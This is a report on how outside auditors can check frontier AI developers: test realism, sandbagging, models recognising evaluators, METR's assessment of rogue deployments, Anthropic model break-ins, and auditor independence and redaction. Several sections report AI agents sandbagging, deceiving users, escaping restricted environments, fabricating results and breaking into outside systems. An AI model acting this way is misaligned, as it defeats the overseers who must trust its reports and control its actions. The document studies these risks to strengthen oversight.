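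More realistic tests help but are difficult to make. Testers sometimes write the beginning of a model's answer to see whether it will continue behaving badly, but the model can sometimes tell. UK AISI found that, when asked, Claude Opus 4.5 could identify text inserted against its preferences in 9 to 35 percent of cases, with no false alarms. Testers with white-box access can also suppress the internal states that represent being tested, as Anthropic tried with Claude Mythos Preview. If a model behaves worse with those states suppressed, its ordinary test results overstated how well it behaves. This method is only as reliable as the tools for finding those states, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe."

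A model could also sandbag, or deliberately underperform, on capability tests. If it recognized a test of weapons knowledge and gave wrong answers, it would look harmless. An auditor can compare the model's scores on dangerous questions with its scores on harmless questions of similar difficulty. A large gap is a reason to investigate, though it may only mean that the developer removed dangerous material from the training data. In the experiment by Taylor and colleagues, the auditors could not reliably tell which models were hiding an ability, but retraining recovered the hidden ability.

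Evaluation awareness matters least for tests of filters. A filter is usually a separate program that screens text, and it works the same way whether or not the model detects that it is being tested.

### Models that recognize the person

A model may also recognize the tester. *User awareness in frontier models*, by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, reported a study for Transluce in August 2026 that varied who the user appeared to be and kept the tasks the same. The researchers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which includes the user's email address in the text the model reads. They also added a note with the user's name and profession.

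The study used 280 identities in four groups of 70: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and invented ordinary Americans as the baseline. Each identity gave Claude about 100 items on each of four tasks. In the first task, Claude chose an action in an ethical dilemma and said how confident it was that it would really act that way. In the other three, it estimated its chance of solving a very hard exam question, graded another answer out of 10, and responded to a possibly harmful request.

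The average effects were small. With well-known people in AI, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident about its own actions and 1.5 points less confident about the exam questions than with ordinary users. Its grades were 0.11 points lower. It also reasoned before answering more often, by 4 percentage points on the dilemmas and 10 on the possibly harmful requests. It refused at about the same rate. The invented people with AI employers produced weaker effects in the same direction, so the employer seems to matter as well as the name.

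Some individuals' identities produced much larger effects. When the user was identified as Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude's confidence in its own actions fell by 5 points, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat her requests as suspicious. It was 14 points more likely to be suspicious of the linguist Emily Bender. Zhong and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had sought special treatment, and think the behavior is an accident of training. They then tested Askell's identity on 24 models from six families. Twenty-two reported lower confidence than with an ordinary user, and the difference was statistically significant for 16.

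An auditor is unlikely to catch this by reading the model's reasoning, which rarely mentions it. In the main experiment, Claude's reasoning referred to a recognizable user in 0.84 percent of trials. Older models mentioned the user more often, with Claude Opus 4.5 doing so in 30 percent of its reasoning and GLM-4.6, a Chinese model, in 64 percent. The newest Claude and GPT models did so in under 3 percent, though Gemini 3.5 Flash, also a recent model, did so in 63 percent.

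The study is weaker evidence about high-stakes behavior. It mostly measured what models said about themselves in response to fixed questions, and the researchers expanded only tasks that had shown an effect in a pilot. The several tasks they dropped tended to have clear right answers. The study therefore gives little reason to distrust a hacking test that a model either passes or fails, but more reason to distrust tests of judgment or caution run by someone logged in with a safety organization's email address. With little extra work, auditors can check whether the tester's identity affects the results by running some of their tests under ordinary identities and comparing.

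### Sampling real use

Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, told Krywko that testing environments "cannot be trusted alone" and that auditors need to sample a model "when it doesn't think that you're looking." Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce and co-wrote the user study, was not convinced that having people review random interactions would help. "It doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen," he said.

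Chiodo's proposal would deal with two of the problems above, because the model would have no test to detect and a random sample of real conversations is representative of real use. The 3/*n* bound therefore applies. If an auditor reads 3,000 random conversations from one week and finds no failures, the failure rate that week was probably below one in a thousand.

Sampling users' conversations can't inform the decision to release a model, because there is nothing to sample until somebody uses it. It would also miss very rare failures, because nobody can read 3 million conversations. An AI system could, but the auditor would then have to verify that system too. The users have not agreed to let an auditor read their messages, either.

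Transluce combined simulated users with data from real chats to study how models respond to people in a mental health crisis. Fried and Mills (2026) reported in *AI safety gaps* that OpenAI and Anthropic scanned a week of their users' chats and gave Transluce anonymized patterns, but not the conversations. Transluce used these patterns to make 157 simulated users more realistic, then ran more than 50,000 conversations between them and 77 model versions. Simulation puts no real person at risk, and it allows a fair comparison because the same simulated user can talk to every model. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2 to 36 percent of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69 to 82 percent for a group of older models that included GPT-4o.

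Transluce designed many of the simulated users as difficult cases, so these percentages don't estimate how often this happens to real users. Transluce also ran only about 650 conversations per model version, so a behavior that never appeared with one version could still occur in almost 0.5 percent of such conversations.

Steinhardt is right about the period before release, when simulation is the only option. After release, Chiodo's method is the better way to check how good the simulations were. If an auditor finds a behavior much more often in real conversations than in comparable simulated ones, either the simulations left something out or the model distinguished them from real conversations.

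### Repeating the company's own tests

Auditors rarely have time to repeat every test that a company ran, so they repeat a sample. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which describes practice among the frontier developers that belong to this industry group, suggests choosing results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. An auditor who wants to catch selective reporting as well could proceed like this:

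1. The company lists every test it ran on the model, including those it abandoned or left out of its published report.
2. The auditor chooses the important results and adds several tests at random, so that the company can't predict the sample.
3. The company provides the same version of the model, the exact prompts, the scoring rules, and settings such as temperature, which controls how much the answers vary.
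4. The auditor runs each test several times and compares the results with a margin set in advance.
5. If a result falls outside the margin, the auditor reads the transcripts from both sides to find out why.

The margin is necessary because models don't give the same answer every time. If a model passes about half of 200 tasks, two runs can differ by about 10 percentage points through chance alone. When Transluce repeated Terminal-Bench, it found a gap of 11.4 points between the two OpenAI models, compared with 6.5 on the official leaderboard. The same model led both times, and a repeat often can't confirm more than that. The Frontier Model Forum adds that companies may be unable to share some of the prompting techniques or equipment behind a result, and that a repeat can reveal mistakes in the original scoring.

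Repeating a test can confirm its score but cannot show that it measures the right thing, so someone also has to review the test's design. For example, if a biology test measures knowledge of textbook microbiology instead of the ability to make a weapon, an auditor who repeats it will learn nothing about that ability. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a design review planned to last six weeks from early December 2026. Its staff plan to examine how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating, using transcripts of past runs and the models' unedited reasoning. They will see only a selection of the tests, and OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more. Transluce plans to publish which requests OpenAI declined.

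### Is the tested model the one people use?

Test results are of little use to the public if the company releases a different model. METR (2026) dated its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 to September 23, almost seven weeks before the release on November 9. Elsewhere it calls the version it tested "Model 3 Early," which suggests it was not final. METR was right to disclose this, but readers can't tell from the disclosure how much the model changed before release.

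The most direct way to check that customers are served the same weights that were tested is to take a fingerprint of the weights during the test, as a secure enclave does with its software, and compare it with one taken on the machines that serve customers. This requires access to those machines, or an enclave that can attest to what they are running.

Checking that weights match isn't enough, however, because products with the same weights can behave differently. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that the two products are the same underlying model, so their weights would have the same fingerprint, yet one blocks requests that the other answers. The check also has to cover the filters, the standing instructions, the tools, and the rules for choosing which model handles a request. In July 2026, users complained that Fable 5 had become less capable. According to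 paddo, outside testers found that its weights had not changed, but that a filter was sending the hardest tasks to the older Opus 4.8.

Some changes would be harder for users to notice. Mowshowitz recounts in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic planned to alter certain requests about building frontier models without telling the user. It dropped the plan within 48 hours, after protests, and now tells users when it has switched them to Opus 4.8.

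An auditor without access to the company's machines can send the same questions to the tested version and to the public product and compare the answers. Transluce did something similar in its mental health study because most evaluators test through an API while most people use an app. Using special access from three developers, it found that apart from banners pointing to sources of help, the apps were not generally safer than the APIs. Such a comparison can prove that two systems differ, but not that they are the same. If a company secretly rerouted one request in a thousand, an auditor who sent 300 random requests would have about a 74 percent chance of never triggering the change.

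## Examining the company as well as its models

An auditor who has thoroughly tested a company's most popular model, and confirmed that customers get the same version, still may not know whether the company is running a stronger model for its own staff or keeping the weights on a server that hundreds of engineers can read. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for judging a whole company by one part of it. They think auditors can easily do this by accident, because the parts that are easiest to examine aren't necessarily the riskiest. At the end of 2025, outside assessors still concentrated on models and gave comparatively little attention to how companies made decisions about them.

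### Four ways a correct finding can mislead

Frontier developers usually have several systems, including unfinished versions, previews for partners, versions adapted for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor who sees only the best-behaved of these may miss risks in the others, a problem Brundage and colleagues call portfolio blindness. The break-ins by Anthropic's models illustrate this. The models ran without the released products' safeguards, as is standard in tests of hacking ability, and one was an internal research model. Anthropic later found that the filters on Claude Fable 5, a public product, would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. An auditor who tested only Fable 5 could have correctly praised its filters without seeing the runs that did the damage.

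A correct finding can also go out of date. Suppose an auditor tests a customer service assistant that can only answer questions, and reports that the worst it can do is give bad advice. A month later the company lets it issue refunds. The weights are the same, but the assistant can now give away money, and nobody has tested whether a customer could trick it into doing so. This kind of change is called configuration drift, and a looser filter or a new rule for choosing which model answers can have a similar effect. The change may apply only to some users or at some times of day, which makes it hard to notice from outside.

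An AI system may be dangerous even if each of its parts is safe alone. For example, a firm might have one AI assistant that reads its email but can't send anything, and another that updates its website but can't see anything confidential. Each would pass a test on its own. But if an engineer connects them so that the second can get information from the first, a confidential email could end up on the website. Testing parts separately can also overstate a system's risk, since strong controls may keep the risk low even when the model has alarming abilities. The auditor therefore has to test the assembled system, with the tools and permissions it has in real use.

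A company may guard its public product well, with identity checks, request limits and staff who look for abuse, but leave the model's weights exposed on its research computers. A favorable report on the product would then miss the largest risk, because the product's protections don't apply to a stolen copy of the model. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have taken AI research from at least two frontier developers, and think there are probably many more cases that the public doesn't know about.

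To avoid these errors, they want a lead auditor to combine evidence about the models and the systems around them, the computing hardware, and governance (who decides what and how). Evidence about governance also helps the auditor judge the other evidence. For example, the auditor should read a safety document more skeptically if the people who wrote it would have lost a bonus by delaying the release.

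This wider scope makes audits slower and more expensive, and Brundage and colleagues admit that it is hard to achieve in practice. It matters less for a small developer that has one model and does little else, because auditing the model comes close to auditing the company, but the two audits are very different for a developer with dozens of internal versions.

### What the auditor asks for

The table lists five things an auditor of a whole company should examine. Brundage and colleagues propose giving auditors access to most of the kinds of records it lists. The failures in the table are illustrative.

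| What the auditor examines | Record requested | A finding that counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of models | A dated list of every model and version in use, including internal ones, with its users, tools, permissions and safeguards | Staff are using a model that isn't on the list. |
| Security of weights | Every place where the company stores a copy, the accounts that can read it, the access logs and the latest report from security testers | A former employee's account can still copy the weights. |
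| Release decisions and exceptions | The completed release checklist, the signed decision, objections that staff raised, and every requirement that someone waived | Someone signed the release before the required tests had finished, and nobody recorded an exception. |
| Incident records | A log of incidents and near misses, with the dates when each one happened, when staff noticed it and when they fixed it | The company marked a fault as fixed, but the auditor can still reproduce it. |
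| Staff interviews | An organization chart and staff list from which the auditor chooses whom to interview | Two managers each believe that the other has the authority to stop a release. |

The auditor needs the inventory of models first, because they can't examine a model without knowing it exists. Internal models deserve particular attention because staff may use a new model long before customers can. To check that the list is complete, the auditor can compare it with the company's records of how it used its computing power. If the listed models account for only 80 percent of the processor hours, the company has to explain the rest. The explanation may be innocent, such as losing track of some experiments, but that would still be an audit finding because the company can't manage the risks of a model it has forgotten.

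To check how well a company protects its model weights, the auditor can draw on the penetration testers whom companies already hire to try to break into their systems. Brundage and colleagues want the lead auditor to see these testers' findings, so that nobody overlooks problems specific to AI, such as tampering with training data. The auditor needs good security too, because a list of where the weights are and who can read them would be valuable to a thief. According to METR's *Updates*, attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

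A company may have a good reason to waive a release requirement, and a sensible procedure allows a named person to do so in writing, with a reason and an end date. But the auditor should count the exceptions, because a company that has waived the same test for four of its last five releases doesn't really require that test. An AAL-2 auditor reads the decision records afterwards, while an AAL-3 auditor sees exceptions as the company makes them, when it has had less time to make its reasons look better.

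The most useful figure in an incident log is often the delay between an event and its discovery. The earliest of the three break-ins that Anthropic first disclosed happened in April 2026 and went unnoticed for roughly three months, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar. Anthropic began its review on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Another break-in, in January, went unnoticed until August. An auditor reading the company's incident log in June would have found none of these cases. An empty log is therefore reassuring only if the company can show how it looks for incidents.

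Interviews let the auditor compare the written procedure with what staff actually do. The auditor should choose people from the safety, security, policy and product teams, interview them without their managers present, and ask each one to describe the last release step by step. Staff may mention undocumented habits, such as a team regularly skipping a check when a deadline is close. But an employee may have a grudge, own shares in the company or fear for their job, so interviews are weak evidence by themselves. They are probably most useful for deciding which records to ask for next.

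A company could pass on all five counts and still have a serious problem, because good records don't establish whether its AI systems would act against it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people talk of "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it. AI companies make few structured claims about loss of control that anyone could cleanly verify, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control, so auditors have no standard to compare practice with. An outsider can still collect the available evidence and judge how much danger it indicates, as METR tried to do with four companies in early 2026.

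### METR's assessment of four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* assesses the danger from AI agents that developers use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot, which had an assessment window of February 16 to March 16, 2026, and METR published the report that May. METR assessed companies rather than particular models, and designed the exercise so that it could be repeated periodically without waiting for the next release. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls this approach much more promising for misalignment risks than the usual practice of assessing a single model when it goes on sale. By that point, a company's own staff may have been using the model for months.

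Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw written reasoning. Each also supplied unpublished information about what the models could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast progress was. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* quotes some of the answers. Google reported using AI assistance in "almost all work that involves writing code," and OpenAI described it as "embedded in day-to-day R&D workflows." Anthropic had also let a METR researcher test its monitoring from inside the company in a separate project, and METR included the findings. METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so its summary gives a single list of what all four supplied.

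The exercise then went through these steps:

1. METR tested the models and combined the results with the companies' information and with public sources, such as the technical reports published with models.
2. It wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its unpublished information METR could disclose.
4. METR wrote the public report. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication, as notice rather than for approval, and made minor edits after reading their comments.

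METR asked whether agents could start a "rogue deployment," which it defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. A small one might be a few agents that keep running unnoticed on the company's processors after their task has ended. METR divided the evidence into means, motive and opportunity.

METR judged the agents' means using six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and the companies' statements about their own use of AI. Where progress was easy to check, agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. In one benchmark, they rebuilt complex programs without seeing the original code. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and predicting an opponent's actions. According to Secure AI Now, agents often had permissions comparable to those of human employees, and METR knew of no company that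 strictly required people to oversee the agents' actions.

To assess motive, METR looked mainly at what agents had done in practice, and put little weight on standard tests of tendencies or staged demonstrations of bad behavior. Its report documents 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by escaping a restricted environment or fabricating results, according to The Decoder. METR drew these from public reports, cases companies had shared with it privately, and its own tests. It concluded that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. But outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

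As for opportunity, company monitoring caught many instances of harmful behavior, though its quality varied. Outsiders found gaps in it in later tests, and companies have since widened its coverage.

METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. This is a judgment about what agents could have done, not a report that any had started a rogue deployment. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months.

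METR states at the start of the public report that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. METR decided what counted as important and acknowledges that this was subjective. Companies also removed some interesting details that supported the main claims, and METR didn't mark every such removal. But the conclusion was unflattering to the companies, so the redactions probably didn't soften it much. METR couldn't make as strong a statement about redactions in its heavily redacted November assessment of AI research at Anthropic.

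A bigger limitation is that a company could drop out for any reason, without the public hearing about it, until it approved the release of its information. Readers know that four companies stayed to the end, but they can't tell whether a fifth saw an unwelcome private report and left. If companies with worse results are more likely to leave, the published results will be too favorable.

METR acknowledges that it depends on good relations with the companies. It objected to redactions only when it thought they mattered a lot, and it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. A commenter on METR's summary wrote that the "evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." METR stands by its conclusions but says that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability, and that future assessments need clearer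 standards for what companies must disclose.

The incident evidence also has a gap that METR could not have known about. The January break-in at Anthropic happened weeks before the assessment began but was still undiscovered. Even an honest list of known incidents leaves out any the company hasn't noticed.

The *Frontier Risk Report* is also narrower than the checklist above. METR examined one danger, AI agents acting without permission, and did not set out to judge whether thieves could steal the weights or whether managers had followed their release rules. An auditor could use the checklist to establish what the company is running and an assessment like METR's to judge how dangerous it is.

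### When findings expire

METR published the *Frontier Risk Report* about nine weeks after the assessment window closed, and some of the predicted increase in risk may already have happened by then. The delay was longer for its review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's August risk report. METR published that review on November 5, and its conclusion that catastrophic risk was low applied to the company's models as of July 15. Both delays were reasonable for careful work, but readers who assume the findings date from publication will think the evidence is newer than it is.

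Brundage and colleagues propose checking different parts of a company on different schedules because those parts change at different speeds. Governance, safety culture and the procedures for releases and incidents change slowly, so an auditor can examine them in depth once or twice a year. If the same committee is still approving releases under the same rules, the auditor would learn little by interviewing its members every month.

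A new training run, a release or a serious incident should trigger a review of the findings it might affect. For a release, the auditor would check whether the company had carried out the required tests and installed the safeguards it had promised. A yearly audit could not replace these reviews, because a company could release several models between audits.

Settings such as filters and tool permissions can change within hours, too fast for human reviewers, so an auditor needs automated checks. For example, a program could compare the live settings with the approved ones every hour. If an engineer loosens a filter, the program alerts the auditor, who suspends the finding about that filter until someone has tested the new setting. Findings that don't depend on the filter, such as whether the safety team can stop a release, remain valid.

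Other industries already treat approval as conditional. A company with an information security certificate has to maintain its controls continuously, and an aviation firm has to apply for an amended approval if it changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements. AI companies are harder to supervise because they change their systems more often, and some effects appear only gradually. There is also no agreement on how large a change should trigger a new review. If the auditor sets the threshold too low, alerts come so often that people stop reading them, but a threshold that is too high lets a company build a very different system through small changes that never trigger a review.

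Comparing each new version with the one the auditor approved, rather than with the previous day's, would catch that kind of gradual change. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that each certificate name the model version, safety settings and products it covers, along with the changes that would require another review. Companies would tell auditors about changes in advance. Giving each finding a fixed end date would also be sensible, in case the company and the automated checks both miss an important change.

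### METR's inquiry into the Anthropic incidents

After a serious incident, an outside investigator has to find out what happened and whether earlier findings were wrong. METR is doing this kind of review at Anthropic following the 2026 break-ins. Under the agreement Anthropic described in September, METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. The two sides can extend the review beyond its initial eight weeks, and Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as METR thought necessary.

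The wide access matters because Anthropic's first search was too narrow. After finding the fourth incident, the company widened its search from roughly 141,000 transcripts to 481 million. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. But Anthropic was still relying on its own model to find misconduct by its own models, and the faulty first search had also used an AI agent.

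METR could check this result by reading some of the transcripts that Claude cleared, but a purely random sample wouldn't prove much. If METR read 3,000 and found no incidents, the 3/*n* rule would still allow for incidents in up to about 9,200 of the 9.2 million. It would do better to focus on the transcripts most likely to contain incidents. All four known incidents happened in hacking tests built by the same outside partner, so similar tests would be a good place to start.

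The inquiry also gives METR a reason to reconsider its own work. In its March review of the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, METR accepted Anthropic's claim that its tests had found no evidence of dangerous, coherent goals. Neither organization knew at the time that an early version of the same model had broken into outside systems in January. Anthropic admits that its pre-release testing gave no warning of misalignment this severe, which weakens any earlier conclusion that relied on clean test results. The incident doesn't refute the claim about goals, because Anthropic's investigation found no evidence that the models had any goal beyond their assigned task. However, Anthropic had made only a preliminary assessment of the January incident when it announced the agreement, and METR is to investigate that incident along with the other three.

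METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* adds another question for such inquiries: whether a developer's training may suppress evidence of worse misalignment. If it does, a company could see fewer incidents even though its models had not become safer. An investigator could not answer this from transcripts alone and would also need to know how the company trained the model.

METR's findings do not appear to be public yet, so the fullest public account of what went wrong is still Anthropic's own. On December 5, 2026, METR's home page featured its investigation of the OpenAI incident but no report on the Anthropic incidents. If the eight weeks began when Anthropic announced the agreement in September, they have run out, and there is no public sign of whether the two sides extended them. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team has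 also had employee-like access at Anthropic since October for its wider risk assessments. In the letter from Casar's office, members of Congress asked Anthropic to commit to publishing METR's findings on the incidents in full, and to say by what date.

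## Who audits, who pays and who may publish

METR is investigating the break-ins at Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to it, on terms the two negotiated. Most outside checks on frontier developers begin with this kind of agreement, so even an honest evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient with the company.

### When the client picks the auditor

Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest. A company hires and pays the firm that checks its accounts, and can switch to another if it dislikes the result. The usual example is Enron, an American energy trader that went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding large debts in off-the-books partnerships. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services, including consulting, so an audit partner who upset Enron risked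 losing both. Andersen's staff also destroyed Enron documents as an investigation approached. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had almost entirely shut down.

A trial in India produced much better evidence on how common the problem is and whether paying auditors differently would help, neither of which a single scandal can show.

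### The Gujarat trial

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that could pollute heavily had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions every year and report the results to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test an alternative and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

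They took 473 plants and randomly put about half of them under new rules for two years. The other plants kept the old system. The new rules had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, so the plant had no say over the money.
3. A second team went back to some of the plants, also chosen at random, and repeated the measurements.
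4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those of the second team.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in the air, but the researchers' own measurements put the figure at 59 percent. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that the auditors had picked a convenient number. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time also reported more truthfully under the new one, so the incentives seem to have mattered more than the auditors' characters.

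The plants' emissions also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between readings, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. Because the plants got all the changes together, the trial can't show how much each one contributed.

### What carries over to AI

Central payment would be the easiest part to copy. Every frontier developer could pay into one fund, and a body that none of them controls could hire the auditors. An AAL-2 audit costs about $1 million or more, which the companies that signed the White House accord could readily afford.

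Assigning auditors at random is harder. Gujarat could do it because any competent auditor could measure the particles in a chimney. Only a handful of organizations can examine a frontier developer, and they specialize, so random assignment might send experts on deception to check a company's defenses against bioweapons. The managers of the fund would have to choose the auditors themselves. They could still make smaller decisions at random, such as which findings a second team rechecks.

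AI evaluators also have very few potential clients, so one that falls out with a frontier developer loses a large share of them. An auditor in Gujarat who lost one factory could look for work at hundreds of others.

Auditors can be paid for accuracy only if there is a right answer to compare theirs with. A second team can rerun a hacking test, but no instrument measures whether a model would turn against its developer, so nobody could tell which of two auditors was more accurate about that. A partial substitute would be to plant faults in a model, as Marks and colleagues did when they trained one to have a hidden objective, and to pay auditors according to how many they find. This would reward auditors for finding only the kinds of faults that someone thought to plant.

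The factories in Gujarat had a reason to clean up because the audit reports went to a regulator that could shut them down. Honest reports about AI companies would do less good if they went to people with no power to act on them.

Some evaluators avoid the payment problem by refusing payment. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that the company offered compensation to all its outside assessors, that some declined it, and that payment never depended on the results. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no money from Anthropic for its autumn study of automated research, though it used free tokens (the units in which companies sell model use).

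Refusing a company's money helps, but an evaluator still needs access that only the company can grant. The company can pressure the evaluator by threatening to end that access, much as it could by threatening to stop paying. Donations don't fully solve the problem either, since AVERI's donors include current and former employees of frontier developers.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on October 15. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR team has company equipment, workspace and internal tools.

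OpenAI followed on November 16. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR; Transluce; Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive or work against their developers; and Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models. Apollo Research, in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce, in its announcement, explain the terms they accepted. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes further terms from Apollo and OpenAI.

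| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six METR staff, since October | Six Apollo staff for four months; Transluce staff for six weeks from early December; teams from METR and Goodfire |
| Scope | METR's assessments of risk at the company | Apollo: whether models try to undermine human control. Transluce: how good OpenAI's own alignment tests are. METR: misbehavior during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward). Goodfire: models' internals during training |
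| Access | "Employee-like" | Selected models, data and documents; for Apollo, staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| Payment | None to METR for its study of automated research; free tokens | None to Transluce; OpenAI pays for computing and provides devices and workspace |
| Redaction | In METR's November reports, Anthropic could remove any non-public information; METR could disclose this and say whether it mattered | OpenAI may request removal of confidential information; Apollo and Transluce may explain how this affects their conclusions |
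| Delay | METR published its study a week after finishing work at Anthropic | OpenAI sees Transluce's report before release, and can ask assessors to delay publication |
| Right to publish | Anthropic has no veto | Apollo and Transluce will publish reports, but Transluce may not publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use |

Anthropic's arrangement is broader on paper. Transluce says its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects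 to deepen the relationships over time.

Apollo must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on the approved list. This could matter more than the missing Slack messages, because an employee who wants to report a problem privately can't take it to the assessors without the company finding out. Apollo can publish what it learns in an approved conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

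The ban on publishing results about internal models is another serious gap, because Transluce will have access to at least one of these models. Transluce's full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but the public will read only about models that OpenAI has released.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both loosened their control over outside assessors since 2025. In contract extracts that OpenAI published in November 2025, assessors needed written approval before publishing anything, and the contract terms were confidential, so assessors could not have told readers how the contract limited their work. Apollo's new agreement lets it explain such limits, a right it considers essential. Early in 2026, Anthropic could still have vetoed METR's review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026)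 reports that the company has no veto over the METR team now working there.

Some evaluators are more independent than others. Anthropic wants evaluators who hold no equity in the company they examine and do not depend on it financially or operationally. METR has more access and broader rights to publish than Anthropic's other evaluators, one of which is the consulting firm Accenture. In December 2025, Accenture announced a partnership with Anthropic to sell services built on Claude, and it planned to train about 30,000 of its staff to use Claude. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic, but a consultant that profits from a product and also checks its safety has a conflict like Andersen's.

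Goodfire's findings at OpenAI are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion but that Goodfire declined. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it isn't much of an audit.

### What redaction removes

A right to publish can leave out much of a study's evidence. METR studied automated research at Anthropic for eleven weeks, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and holding around fifteen interviews. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was free to publish this conclusion, but not most of its best evidence.

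METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret. Readers therefore know roughly how much evidence is missing, but they can't check whether METR interpreted it correctly.

On November 27, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland operations, refused on December 4, writing that the redacted material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White conceded that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work."

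Byrne (2026) replied the same day. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to a parliamentary committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by December 11. He has a good point, because the committee is not a rival AI developer. A committee can leak, though, and its members may lack the expertise to judge the evidence. A government institute with security-cleared specialists, such as the UK AI Security Institute, could read the full report and tell Parliament whether it supports METR's conclusions.

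Amodei has said that Anthropic could not redact a finding merely because it was unfavorable, and Apollo's agreement with OpenAI has the same rule. But a fact can be both a trade secret and embarrassing, and then somebody has to decide which was the reason for redacting it. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that redactions will be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one." Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, said that a company that reserves the right to redact in its first proposal has already lost "in terms of safety."

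Chiodo's position is too strict, because some material is too dangerous to publish. The weakness in the current agreements is that the company judges its own redactions. If Transluce disputes one, it can appeal to its contact at OpenAI, then to OpenAI's executives and the board committee. The committee is meant to be independent, but it is part of the OpenAI Foundation. An outside referee who had read both the redacted and unredacted versions could settle such disputes more credibly.

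Delays in publication also need a limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors give developers time to fix a problem before publication. This is sensible for a flaw that attackers could use. Google's Project Zero, which looks for security flaws in other companies' software, normally gives them 90 days and then publishes whether or not they have fixed the problem. Without such a deadline, a company could delay publication of a finding for as long as it failed to fix the fault, possibly forever if the fault is in how the company makes decisions.

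### Does working inside the company compromise the auditor?

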